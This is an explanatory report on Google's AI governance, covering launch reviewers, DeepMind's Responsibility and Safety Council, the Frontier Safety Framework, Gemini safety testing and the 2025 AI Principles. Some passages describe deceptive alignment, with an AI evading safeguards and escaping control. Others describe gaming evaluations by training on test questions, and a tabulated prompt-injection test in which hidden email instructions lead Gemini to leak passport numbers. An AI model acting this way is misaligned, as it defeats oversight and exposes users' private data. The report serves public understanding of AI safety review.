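The fault was not hard to find, however, so a shortage of tests probably does not explain the failure. Even if only one ordinary request in 200 exposed it, a tester who tried 1,000 such requests would have less than a 1 percent chance ($0.995^{1000}$) of never seeing it. Google had plenty of people to try them, as more than 1,000 employees from 39 countries and regions were giving feedback on its products in 2023. Either the testers rarely made ordinary requests, or some of them saw the odd pictures and did not count them as failures.

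The second possibility is quite believable, because the variety was deliberate. According to Morris, Jack Krawczyk, a product lead for Gemini, connected the image generator's design with the AI Principles, one of which was to avoid unfair bias. A tester checking for stereotypes might have passed a picture of a varied group of Vikings, but Google's policies for Gemini models also covered factual accuracy, and a tester checking for that should have failed it. Somebody had to compare the two results and decide which principle took priority.

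The wrong-test explanation has more direct support than the other, though most of that support comes from Google, which had good reason to attribute the failure to a technical mistake rather than to ignored warnings. The two explanations can also overlap, since reviewers with the power to delay the launch could have insisted on testing historical requests and counting refusals, but only if they had thought of it. Google's test records from January 2024 could show which explanation is right, because they may reveal whether anyone saw the problem with pictures of Vikings before the feature launched. If no one did, the power to veto the launch would have made no difference.

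## The breakup of the responsible innovation team in 2024

In April 2024, two months after Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people, Sundar Pichai told employees that the company had "recently moved" some of the teams that dealt with the safety and ethics of its AI into its Trust and Safety department. Others would move from Google Research to Google DeepMind.

Pichai did not name any of the teams in his note. Fox Business gave the clearest account of what happened to the Responsible Innovation team. Citing one unnamed former employee, it reported that Google had disbanded the team and that the company's compliance and trust and safety teams had absorbed it. Google replied that the person's claims were old and misrepresented how it launched products, but its published statement did not mention what had happened to the team. Pichai's note and the former employee's account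 are consistent enough to make the breakup likely.

### The reviewers and the researchers

People often confuse the Responsible Innovation team with the Ethical AI team, another Google group that worked on AI ethics. The Responsible Innovation team assessed other people's projects against the AI Principles. The Ethical AI team, which was part of Google Research, studied the harms of AI and published papers about them.

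Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team until late 2020, when Gebru and Google's executives clashed over a paper that criticized the company's technology. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reported that the executives told her to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru said that Google then fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two weeks later, a group of Google AI researchers sent management a list of demands that included leadership changes.

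In January 2021, Google locked Mitchell out of its network. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company had placed her under internal investigation, and Google later dismissed her as well, according to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*.

On February 18, 2021, Google put the Ethical AI team under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering who had been working on the reliability of its services. Megan Kacholia, whom employees had criticized over Gebru's dismissal, no longer oversaw the team. Hejazi Moghadam's *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google* (2021) announced for the company that Croak had created a center of expertise on responsible AI within Google Research. She reported to Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI. Telecompaper's *Google appoints head of new centre on responsible AI* (2021), citing Reuters, reported that she would manage ten teams, some of which worked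 on accessibility and on fairness in health algorithms.

Croak said in the announcement video that researchers in the field disagreed about principles, and asked, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" Researchers could leave that question open for years, but launch reviewers had to answer it for each product, often while a team was waiting to release it.

The two groups had overlapping interests but belonged to different parts of the company. Gebru's dismissal drew far more attention than most of the reviewers' work, but there is no sign that it changed who reviewed launches.

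### From global affairs to the compliance office

Jen Gennai's Responsible Innovation team began in global affairs. Machine Learning Week's undated conference biography, *Jen Gennai*, gives her title as "Head of Responsible Innovation, Global Affairs". She had previously led user research in Trust and Safety, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. The 2024 move therefore moved at least some of the team's work to her former department.

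In global affairs, the reviewers worked outside the divisions that built and sold products. Their managers had no sales targets but had to defend Google to governments and the public. That probably encouraged caution about anything that might cause a scandal, but it gave the managers less reason to worry about harms that nobody outside Google would notice.

In 2022, Google expanded the team and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google said it wanted "more centralized governance across all Google product areas" and called the move a milestone. The team's new risk framework used methods from the compliance office and matched rules that the United States and the European Union were preparing.

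The compliance office offered some advantages. Product teams are used to obeying compliance staff, and the coming AI laws would give Google a legal reason to keep records of its reviews. But compliance work usually starts from what a rule requires, while the AI Principles also covered choices the law left open, such as whether to sell facial recognition.

By the end of 2022, the team did much more than review projects:

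- It ran an internal website with case studies and advice, which was also the main place to request a review.
- Its product fairness testers, known as ProFair, looked for weaknesses and biases in AI products.
- It trained 423 volunteers in 98 offices to advise colleagues and help with the testing.
- It held workshops in which 34 product and research groups considered the ethics of a project at an early stage.

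The team also ran a six-month fellowship in which employees invented future ethical problems, such as new kinds of deepfakes. Reviewers used these imaginary cases alongside real ones in their decisions. Breaking up the team would mean reassigning all this work or letting it lapse.

The former employee who spoke to Fox Business described a much less orderly operation. Staff assigned reviews through a system called Case Assessment and Operation Sync, or CHAOS, which was only an online form. It set no deadline unless a team was about to launch, and it sent no alerts, so a request could wait for weeks with someone on leave. Many reviewers had no background in AI or other technical work. They could ask a team to test its product, but the team could refuse.

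The same person claimed that, after the reorganization, the risk assessment shifted from how models might affect users to "what is the business risk on us". This contradicts Google's description of the 2022 framework, under which reviewers were supposed to prioritize AI's effects on people and the environment. The claim is more plausible for 2023, when Google was moving the reviews into its system for managing business risk, but this person is still the only source for it.

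### The moves of early 2024

Google had begun to disperse the work before the problems with Gemini's images. In its progress update for 2023, Google wrote that it was trying to "integrate and expand" many of its AI Principles operations "across different functions". It said it was doing this to make its approach more comprehensive, because generative AI raised new problems and was spreading into more products.

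Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety While Others Work 'Around the Clock'* (2024) reported on March 1 that Google had been moving employees between teams since mid-January. Complaints about Gemini did not peak until late February, so the Gemini failure probably did not cause the breakup, though Google may have used it to justify changes already under way. Bloomberg did not mention the Responsible Innovation team, so the exact date of the team's move remains uncertain.

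The department that received the reviewers was laying off fewer than ten people from one group of about 250, while managers asked for volunteers to stand by over the weekend to test Gemini's answers. Unnamed employees told Bloomberg that the wider department was overwhelmed with work, and that some of the people responsible for making Google's AI safe had felt disempowered for the previous year. Google said the layoffs were part of a long-planned reorganization that would give its AI products more support and eventually let it add jobs in trust and safety.

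Pichai presented the April changes mainly as a way to "simplify decisions and help us work better and faster". One change moved all the teams that focused on building AI models into Google DeepMind. Google had already moved the Google Brain lab there from Google Research in 2023, and the remaining model builders in Research now followed. Research's responsible AI teams also moved, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Pichai did not name Croak's center, but it was the obvious home of such teams.

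Pichai ended the note by warning that, although open discussion was important to preserve, Google was a business and not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". The AI Principles owed some of their force to such a fight, over Project Maven in 2018. He was not writing about product reviewers here, but an employee who thought a launch was unethical could reasonably have felt less welcome to say so.

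Gennai had probably left her post by then. After the Gemini failure, Fox Business called her the "then-Director" of Responsible Innovation. A re:publica (2024) biography for a Berlin conference in late May still described her as the team's leader, but it repeats much of Google's older profile word for word and was probably out of date. GetPodcast later introduced her as a consultant who trains business leaders in the responsible use of AI. None of these sources gives a date or a reason for her departure.

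### What each move changed

Google kept the reviewers outside its product divisions but moved the researchers into the organization that built its models.

| Move | New place in the company | Distance from those who build | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers regrouped, 2021 | Croak's center, under Jeff Dean | In the same division as Google Brain | Close to research models |
| Reviewers moved, 2022 | Office of Compliance and Integrity | Outside the product divisions, as before | Dependent on product teams, by the former employee's account |
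| Reviewers moved, apparently, by April 2024 | Trust and Safety | Outside the product divisions, but nearer to product testing | Probably better, through the department's tests |
| Researchers moved, April 2024 | Google DeepMind | Inside the laboratory that builds the models | The closest of the four |

The reviewers' reporting line may have changed less than it appears. The former employee said that Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, oversaw the trust and safety teams, and apparently the compliance office too. If so, the reviewers worked under the same senior executive throughout, and moving between his departments would not have protected them from the kind of pressure he had reportedly put on the executive council before Bard launched.

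Lack of access to models had been a serious problem in the compliance office. According to the former employee, some staff were worried by early results and wanted to examine Bard's training data and its embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words. The employee said this was refused on the grounds that Google was losing to ChatGPT. Reviewers who cannot look inside a model have to judge it by its answers or by what the product team chooses to report. Trust and Safety staff already tested many of Gemini's answers, so reviewers there would at least have had more evidence of their own.

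The researchers had a good reason to move, because Google Research no longer focused on building the large models they were supposed to make safer. In Google DeepMind they could find problems during training, when they are easier to correct. But they lost some independence, since their new managers also wanted the models finished.

It is less clear what happened to the central team's library of precedents. Neither Pichai's note nor Google's report *End-to-end responsibility* (May 2024) explains who would look after it.

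Google kept a classification of possible harms, but it was a poor substitute for a record of decisions. A reviewer could learn from it that synthetic speech may help a fraudster, but not that Google had once refused to release its speech models to the public for that reason, or what conditions a product had to meet. Long-serving staff might have remembered, but the company had just split them up. If the library survived and reviewers in both departments could still search it, this loss would have been small.

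### Google's case and the critics' case

Google wrote in May 2024 that the moves created "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". Laurie Richardson, the vice president in charge of Trust and Safety, signed the report's foreword. Her department could run tests, write rules and enforce them, so a review team did not have to pass a concern to another department before anyone acted on it. Google had also formed a new team to look for unexpected failures in generative AI products, and it applied the same kind of adversarial testing after launch as before, which a written pre-launch review cannot do.

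Common launch requirements were also attractive because they would cover every AI feature, including those from teams that never asked for a review. The former employee's complaints support Google's argument, because a form with no deadlines or alerts was a bad way to handle more than 500 reviews a year, or about two every working day.

The critics object that Google no longer had a central body dedicated to judging the ethics of projects. Trust and Safety mainly deals with harmful content and abuse. Its staff can check whether a chatbot insults people or helps a fraudster, because Google has rules against both. But some projects that Google's reviewers had refused would break no such rule. A tool that labels a face as "embarrassed" or a model that assesses borrowers can work as intended and contain nothing offensive. The objection to those products was that Google should not sell them, at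 least until it understood their effects better.

A specialist department can also ask that question if someone makes it part of the job. But the department may put urgent work first, and Trust and Safety had plenty of it in early 2024.

Dividing responsibility between two organizations also creates a risk of missing faults that arise between a model and the product built on it, such as the one that arose when Google tuned an image model for the Gemini app. The laboratory may assume that the product's reviewers will catch such a fault, while the reviewers assume that the laboratory has already checked for it. Google acknowledged part of this difficulty when it wrote that risks could differ between a model and an application, and that companies still had to work out who should be responsible for which safeguards.

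The critics' general argument is stronger than their account of what Google lost. The central team had an ethical remit in 2023, but its reviewers reportedly could not stop Bard. Google Cloud's own committees made the best-documented refusals of business, which were over credit scoring. Cloud kept a separate review process after the breakup, so losing the central team need not have affected such decisions. The loss mattered more for consumer products, where no comparable committee had a public record of rejecting projects.

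### Who reviewed launches afterwards

After the breakup, Google said more about its review procedures than about the people who carried them out. In a May 2024 report, Google wrote that "reviewers", whom it did not name, assessed a model first and then each product built on it. For a model, they wrote an impact assessment of the benefits and harms of its likely uses, drawing on published research and outside experts. Some product areas had their own launch reviews. The report includes no count of AI Principles reviews to compare with the previous year's 500.

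Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) is more specific about the rules. An application that generates sound or video must include a reliable way to show where the material came from, such as Google's SynthID watermark. One for children may need parental supervision. Reviewers can check these launch requirements without having to argue about ethics. Senior executives still made the final decision, and they also oversaw the rules they applied. Google wrote that these "executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI" examined the test results, safeguards and remaining risks "before making a launch decision".

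That arrangement resembles the old executive council, but Google did not use the council's name or say which departments the executives came from. It also did not explain whether any of them were independent of the product they were judging, which makes their expertise less reassuring to a skeptic.

For models, the decision had moved to Google DeepMind. Google (2025) wrote in an April 2025 filing to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that the laboratory's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed ethics and safety assessments and that its decisions "inform releases". By February 2026, the Launch Review forum approved releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Reflecting the division of labor, Richardson, who ran Trust and Safety, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility at Google DeepMind, jointly announced that report in *Our 2026 Responsible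 AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026).

Outside auditors also examined part of the system. By February 2025, the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace had certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. An auditor who awards one confirms that the company maintains a proper system for handling AI risks, but not that it made the right decision about any particular product.

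In 2026, Google listed several review routes for applications: its launch software, various forums for particular kinds of product, and "centralized expert risk reviews". The expert reviews sound most like the old AI Principles reviews. Google wrote that they checked AI launches against its responsibility standards, "guided by our AI Principles", but did not say who the experts were or whether a product team could overrule them.

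Google's *AI Governance reviews and operations*, an undated page still online in June 2026, describes "a central team" that is "dedicated to ethical reviews" before launch. Its wording closely matches Google's accounts of the Responsible Innovation team, including the consultation of experts in human rights and social science, so Google may have left an old description in place. If the description is current, Google has kept or rebuilt a central group for ethical review but has not publicly named the group or its leader.

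## Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's large models, ran its ethics and safety reviews through the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). The council judged research, models and partnerships against the AI Principles, which the Responsible Innovation team had applied to products. In 2024, the responsible AI researchers from Google Research moved to Google DeepMind, which put them in the same organization as the council and the model builders.

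Almost all the evidence about the council comes from Google. The company has described its model tests in great detail but has explained much less about what the council could do with the results.

### Origin and members

Google DeepMind's undated web page *Responsibility & Safety* calls the RSC "longstanding" but gives no founding date. The council had its present name by December 2023, when *Gemini* (2023), Google's first technical report on its Gemini models, described it as an "interdisciplinary group" that evaluated projects, papers and collaborations.

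Google had formed the laboratory only that April, by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, so "longstanding" makes more sense if the word also covers an earlier body. In a 2022 account of how it released AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, DeepMind described an Institutional Review Committee that did similar work. The RSC probably grew out of that committee.

Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King chair the council. Ibrahim joined DeepMind in 2018 as the first person in her job, according to TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023). Time's *Lila Ibrahim* describes her as leading the laboratory's work on responsibility and governance. In May 2023 she signed a public statement that society should take the risks of AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. King was senior director of responsibility in April 2025 and later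 became a vice president.

Google DeepMind's page lists no other members. Tom Lue, the general counsel, was also head of governance in early 2025, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), but Google has not said whether he sat on the council.

Having the chief operating officer as a chair gave the council some authority, because a product manager would find it hard to ignore her. But she also helped run the laboratory whose models she was reviewing. Google Cloud's committees had the same conflict of interest, since their members worked for the division that would earn money from the deals they assessed.

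The council had a wide remit that covered research, projects and collaborations, according to slides by Belias (2024), the laboratory's head of product policy and partnerships. It advised teams on their "highest impact work", according to the same slides, which suggests it gave some projects much more attention than others. Google's *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone* also mentions the council's help with the safety of Gemini Robotics, the models that control robots.

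### The AGI Safety Council

Google DeepMind also has a similarly named AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

According to Dragan and colleagues, the AGI Safety Council analyzes extreme risks from AGI systems and recommends safety measures. One such risk is deceptive alignment, in which an AI system detects that its goals differ from its instructions and deliberately evades safeguards. The RSC mostly considers the laboratory's current work, including its potential for ordinary harms such as harassment and unfair bias.

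In practice, the two councils' work overlaps. A model that can find weaknesses in computer networks might help a criminal today, and the same skill might one day help an AI system escape its developers' control. Google DeepMind says the councils work closely together, but it has not published a rule for which of them handles a case or what happens if they disagree.

### A Gemini model goes through review

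Google's first Gemini report gives the fullest account of how a model went through review. The company later expanded the report to cover Gemini Advanced, a version of Google's chatbot that used Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models.

Staff began with an impact assessment of the model's likely benefits and harms. They drew on published research, similar exercises at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and informal attempts to find new weaknesses. Their main concerns were factual accuracy, child safety, harmful content, cybersecurity, biological risks, and how the model treated different groups of people. They updated the assessment as the model changed.

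They then wrote model policies that turned these concerns into rules testers could apply. Google called the policies "an indication of launch-readiness". A model that broke them too often was presumably not ready, but Google did not publish what rate of violations it would accept.

The Gemini team ran tests throughout training and used the results to improve the model. A group outside the team ran separate tests, called assurance evaluations, usually at the end of a training run or another milestone. The developers did not see these test questions and received only general findings.

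This separation matters because developers who see the test questions can train the model to pass the test without making it safer in general. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 50 of 1,000 test questions. If the developers train it to answer those 50 properly, it may get a perfect score on the next test and still give harmful answers to 5 percent of users' questions. A council that relied on the perfect score would think the model was much safer than it was.

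Google also gave outside groups several weeks of access to a December 2023 version of Ultra. The groups designed their own tests and wrote their own reports, so they were more independent than anyone inside the company. But they could not examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the version from before safety training. Google wrote that outside testers reported to the Gemini team and to "governance groups", which probably included the RSC.

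The developers then tried to reduce the harms by listing about 20 types, collecting requests that might provoke each one, and training the model on better answers. When a tester asked an older version of Bard to write a credible website claiming that the Earth is flat, it did. A later version that used Gemini Pro explained why the claim was false and suggested how to label such a page as satire.

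Training also cut Gemini Pro's error rate on a set of factual questions from 7.9 to 3.4 percent. On questions that had no proper answer, the share of responses that acknowledged this rose from zero to 69 percent. These were large improvements, but somebody still had to decide whether a model that failed to do this about three times in ten was good enough to release.

Throughout this process, the RSC gave "input and feedback" on the impact assessments, policies, tests and safeguards. It also set specific targets for the tests in important areas, such as child safety. This may have been its most useful power, because whoever sets the targets can influence a launch long before the final meeting. Google did not publish the targets or explain what happened to a model that missed one.

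After the reviews, staff wrote a model card for each "approved" Gemini model. The word implies that someone could refuse approval, but Google did not say who. These first cards were internal records that also helped the company decide what to tell the public.

### Reviewing a model and reviewing an app

Google tested Ultra and Gemini Advanced separately because they could fail in different ways. It ran its content safety tests on the model without the filters that protect users of the app, then tested the app with the filters on.

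If *v* is the share of the model's answers that break the rules and *f* is the share of those answers that the app's filters catch, then the share that reaches users is

$$v \times (1 - f)$$

As an invented example, suppose that 4 percent of a model's answers break the rules and the app's filters catch 90 percent of those answers. Only 0.4 percent of answers would then break the rules in the app, so a council reviewing the model and a team reviewing the app could reasonably reach different conclusions.

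The higher figure still matters because Google also sells access to its models, and other companies build products on them with their own settings. Google let outside testers who used its programming interface turn down some of the filters. If a weaker filter caught only half of the bad answers, users would see bad answers 2 percent of the time, five times as often as in the app.

App testing also covered more of what ordinary users might do. Google had 164 employees from 24 countries submit more than 1,400 queries and conversations to Gemini Advanced. It then opened the app to staff in general, and tens of thousands tried it in the first 14 hours. Product rules covered matters that a model review could not settle, such as extra protection for users under 18.

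A model review can also miss a fault that the product team adds later, such as the tuning behind Gemini's pictures of Vikings.

By 2025, Google had a way to pass information between the two reviews. According to its technical report on the next major generation, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), both the RSC and the teams using the models in products received the findings from the assurance evaluations, and the product teams could add protections such as filters. This reduced the risk that product teams would be unaware of a known weakness, although they still had to decide what to do about it.

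### What the council could decide

Google has described the council's role differently over the years. The latest description in the table comes from *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), which announced joint research with a British government body that tests advanced models.

| Date | The RSC's role | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gave "input and feedback" and set targets for tests | *Gemini* |
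| September 2024 | Evaluated projects against the AI Principles and advised teams | Belias |
| April 2025 | Reviewed assessments and test results, and made decisions that "inform releases" | Google |
| July 2025 | Received test results as part of "model release review" | *Gemini 2.5* |
| December 2025 | Monitored new risks, reviewed assessments and put safeguards in place | Isaac and Larter |

The council has no veto in any of these descriptions. To "inform" a release means to influence a decision that someone else makes. But the April 2025 wording refers to the council's "decisions", which suggests that it did more than comment. In the December description, the council helps introduce safeguards. That could make it more effective, but it would also mean that its members sometimes judged a model they had helped to fix.

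Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks, in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The framework is based on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. By the time of the Gemini 2.5 report, it covered four areas: biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological threats; cybersecurity; the automation of AI research; and deceptive alignment.

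Google DeepMind does not wait for a model to reach one of these levels. It sets a lower alert threshold for each, so that a model below the threshold is unlikely to reach the critical level before the next round of tests. If *C* is the critical level, *g* the fastest likely monthly progress and *t* the number of months between tests, the alert threshold *A* should satisfy

$$A \leq C - g \times t$$

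If, for example, the critical level is a score of 80, models may improve by 5 points a month, and tests take place every three months, the alert threshold should be 65 or lower. If progress speeds up to 8 points a month, a model just below 65 could reach almost 89 before the next test. Google DeepMind would then have to lower the threshold or test about every eight weeks. In its April 2025 filing to the OECD, Google said it might do either if progress made the margin too small.

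Under the February 2025 version of the framework, governance bodies review and approve Google DeepMind's response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind may make it generally available only after the appropriate body has accepted the safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are adequate.

This is the strongest evidence that the RSC could block a release, since a body that has to accept a safety case can also reject it. But the framework names the RSC as only one of several bodies that could make that decision, along with the AGI Safety Council and a compliance council in Trust and Safety, so Google could follow its policy without asking the RSC. The rule also covers only severe risks, so the RSC could not use it to block a model for unfair bias or frequent factual errors.

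The third version extended these reviews to some models that Google used only inside the company, if they could greatly speed up AI research. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called this version the laboratory's "most comprehensive approach yet" in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Helen King co-chaired the council, so the council helped write the rules as well as apply them.

Google DeepMind has not described how a team could appeal the council's decisions. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Google's senior executives could presumably overrule the council. By 2026 a different body, the Launch Review forum, was responsible for formally approving releases.

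### The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card, and called the release experimental. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's product lead, said in an interview that Google would publish a card when the model became generally available and that it had already tested the model for safety.

Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. Critics complained that it contained too little about tests for severe risks. Google gave more detail later that spring, made the model generally available in June, and had published a long technical report by July.

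A lack of information is unlikely to explain the delay. If Google followed the procedure it had described for the first Gemini models, its staff wrote an internal card once the reviews were complete. Google would then have had most of the material it needed when it released the model, and would only have had to decide how much to publish.

Sixty members of the British Parliament signed an open letter in August 2025, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaching the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Google and other companies had signed the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They had promised to assess severe risks before deploying their models and to be open about how they did so, but they could withhold details that would increase the risks or reveal sensitive commercial information.

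Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

The legislators' argument about the purpose of the commitments was strong, because safety information is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model, and for three weeks users of Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card. Their case for an outright breach was weaker, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publication. Google's own promises were just as vague about timing. In its April filing to the OECD, Google wrote that it published model cards and technical reports "regularly", which could mean before a launch or months after it.

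Google's reply also had a weakness, because it mainly addressed whether the company had tested the model, while the complaint was also about what the public had learned and when. Even if Google had tested the model thoroughly in March, that would not have justified saying nothing publicly until April.

According to Jen Gennai, the "experiment" label had limited what reviewers could recommend about Bard. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the label postponed publication. It may also have affected how the Frontier Safety Framework applied, because the rule about accepting a safety case covered general availability, so a company could let many people use an experimental model before the rule took effect.

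It is also unclear when the RSC reviewed Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google wrote in the technical report that the council had received the results of the assurance evaluations. But the report covers versions of the model up to early June and does not state when the council saw the results for the March version.

### What the Gemini 2.5 tests found

The technical report shows the kind of evidence the council had. Google called the assurance evaluations "arms-length" because people outside the development team ran them to help decide on a release. It reported that the Gemini 2.5 models met or exceeded its launch thresholds for child safety. The models also broke content rules less often than earlier models in most kinds of test, though more often when responding to images than to text.

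Testers showed the models pictures of people and asked questions that nobody could answer from the picture alone. The models should have refused, but they were more likely to guess when the person had lighter skin. Google reported this difference but did not say how large it was or whether the council had asked for a correction.

Google also used other AI models to attack Gemini automatically. In these tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced dangerous content 24.3 percent of the time, compared with 43.5 percent for the earlier 1.5 Pro. Ordinary users would see far less of it, because the attacks were designed to provoke bad answers and were refined based on which ones worked.

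A separate test concerned email. An attacker sent the user a message with hidden instructions, and the user then asked Gemini for a summary of recent messages. If the attack worked, Gemini sent private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker. All the messages and passport numbers were fictional. Google tried three ways of writing the hidden instructions and tested the best result of each on 500 new scenarios:

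| Method of attack | Success against Gemini 1.5 Pro | Success against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model suggests and improves the wording | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Random text added to a direct request | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| Persuasive stories and role-play | 87.8% | 30.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly safer than its predecessor, but two of the three methods still succeeded more than half the time. Whether that was acceptable depended on how Google planned to use the model, because it mattered little for a chatbot that could not open a user's email but a great deal for an assistant that could read and send messages. This is a good reason to review each product separately, even after the council has reviewed the model.

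Google concluded that 2.5 Pro had not reached any critical level for severe risks. In one set of hacking exercises, the model solved 74 of 76 easy problems and 11 of 13 medium ones, but only one of 13 hard ones. In another set, it solved six of 12 hard problems. These results reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, so Google began preparing a response plan with more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

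Under the February 2025 framework, a governance body should have approved that plan. Google did not say which body approved it or whether that body asked for changes. That information would have shown whether the RSC had the power to approve such plans in practice.

### Gemini 3 and the council's unpublished decisions

Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro when it launched the model in November 2025, avoiding a repeat of the dispute over 2.5 Pro. The following month, Isaac and Larter wrote that outside experts, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, had helped test Gemini 3. In the same passage, they described the RSC's general duties but did not mention any decision the council had made about the model.

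Neither the technical report on the first Gemini models nor the one on Gemini 2.5 describes a model that the council delayed or sent back for more work. The most specific action the two reports attribute to the council is setting the evaluation targets in 2023, and Google did not publish those targets.

The older AI Principles reviews left a somewhat better public record. Google chose which cases to publish, but readers could learn that its reviewers had rejected credit scoring and withheld a speech model. Google DeepMind has published many more test results for Gemini than the central team ever did for a product, and outside experts can use them to check some of the company's safety claims. However, the results do not show whether the council ever disagreed with the people who wanted to release a model.

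## The rewritten AI Principles of 2025

In February 2025, Google replaced the AI Principles it had published in 2018. The new version, also called *AI Principles*, has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It has no list of applications that Google will not pursue. The rewrite changed the standard that Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and the reviewers of Google's products used to judge projects.

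### What changed, clause by clause

The table sets the new text beside the 2018 principles.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where likely benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks and downsides | Develop and deploy where likely benefits "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks |
| Unfair bias | Avoid unjust effects on people, especially over race, gender, income, belief and other listed traits | Avoid unfair bias, with no list of traits |
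| Safety | Be "appropriately cautious", test, and monitor after release | Rigorous design, testing, monitoring and safeguards |
| Accountability | Feedback, explanations and appeal, under human direction and control | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback |
| Privacy | Notice and consent, privacy safeguards, control over data | "Promoting privacy and security" |
| Science | Rigor, integrity, open inquiry and shared knowledge | Scientific method, open inquiry and "rapid iteration" |
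| Intellectual property | No mention | Respect for intellectual property rights |
| Likely uses | Four factors for judging them | No mention |
| Overall harm | Banned, unless benefits substantially outweigh risks | Covered by the first row |
| Weapons | Banned if their principal purpose is to injure people | No mention |
| Surveillance | Banned if it violates internationally accepted norms | No mention |
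| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight that helps "align with" them |

Most of the seven objectives survive in a shorter form, but some of the cuts matter to the people an AI system affects. In 2018 Google promised opportunities for explanation and appeal, which people would want if an AI system denied them a loan, but the new text offers only feedback.

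In 2025 Google also replaced its 2018 statements of what it "will" and "will not" do with lists of activities under each heading, such as promoting privacy or investing in safety research. It is much harder for an outsider to prove that Google has failed to promote privacy than that it has built a weapon.

Google dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance, and turned its ban on technologies that violate human rights into an aim to respect those rights. The ban on overall harm had always required weighing benefits against risks, and Google kept that requirement in substance.

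### How a ban helps a reviewer

A ban asks what a project is, while a balancing test asks how much good and harm it will do. If *B* stands for the expected benefits, *R* for the expected risks and *k* for whatever "substantially" means, both texts require

$$B > k \times R$$

Under the 2018 text, a project also had to fall outside the bans, whatever the value of *B*. Reviewers who thought a project was a weapon could refuse it without estimating how many jobs it would create or how many soldiers it would protect. Under the 2025 text, approval depends almost entirely on the inequality, and the product team can always argue for a launch by raising its estimate of the benefits or adding a safeguard that lowers the risks.

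The bans still left much open to interpretation. A team could use the loophole for general-purpose tools or claim that no international norm covered a new kind of surveillance. Google could also change the list, and later editions of the 2018 text included a warning that the list "may evolve".

There is also a serious case for letting reviewers weigh benefits against harms. Software that helps an invaded country aim at the invading army is plainly a weapon, so the old text ruled it out, but many people would think it right to supply it. A reviewer who may weigh benefits can take that into account. But the same reviewer has weaker grounds for refusing when a sales team makes a similar argument for a much worse customer.

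### One surveillance deal under both texts

**The following deal and its scores are invented.** An interior ministry asks Google to build a custom system that compares faces on 20,000 street cameras with photographs of missing children and wanted suspects. The police may add anyone to the list without a court order. The system also keeps a record of where everybody else has been for a year.

Under the 2018 text, reviewers would start with the ban on surveillance that violates international norms. Google's 2022 pilot framework used four criteria to test this: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Finding missing children is a legitimate aim, and the ministry's own law may permit the system. But the project fails on necessity and proportionality because the police do not need a year of everyone's movements to find a child. The reviewers can refuse it on those grounds without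 weighing how many children it might find.

The ministry could then drop the archive and require a court order for each name. That version might fall outside the ban, in which case the reviewers would weigh its benefits and risks. Two of the four factors would count against it, because Google would be building a custom product and the police could easily adapt it to follow journalists.

Under the 2025 text, reviewers first weigh benefits against risks. Suppose they score the benefits at 60 and the risks at 40, a ratio of 1.5. They decide that "substantially" means at least two to one, so they refuse the deal. The sales team then offers access logs and a yearly audit, arguing that these halve the risks to 20. The ratio is now three to one, and the reviewers approve the deal even though the archive still exists.

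The reviewers' best remaining argument would be the human rights clause. But that clause calls for "appropriate" oversight to keep a project consistent with those rights, and the sales team can present its audit as that oversight. The reviewers could still reject the project, but only if they won a dispute over estimates.

### Google's reasons and its critics

Google explained the rewrite in *Our 2024 report and ongoing work*, a blog post that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote. It gave three main reasons:

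- AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used.
- The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies had published frameworks of their own, which gave companies a common baseline.
- Countries were competing for leadership in AI, and Google believed that democracies should lead and should work with companies on AI that "supports national security".

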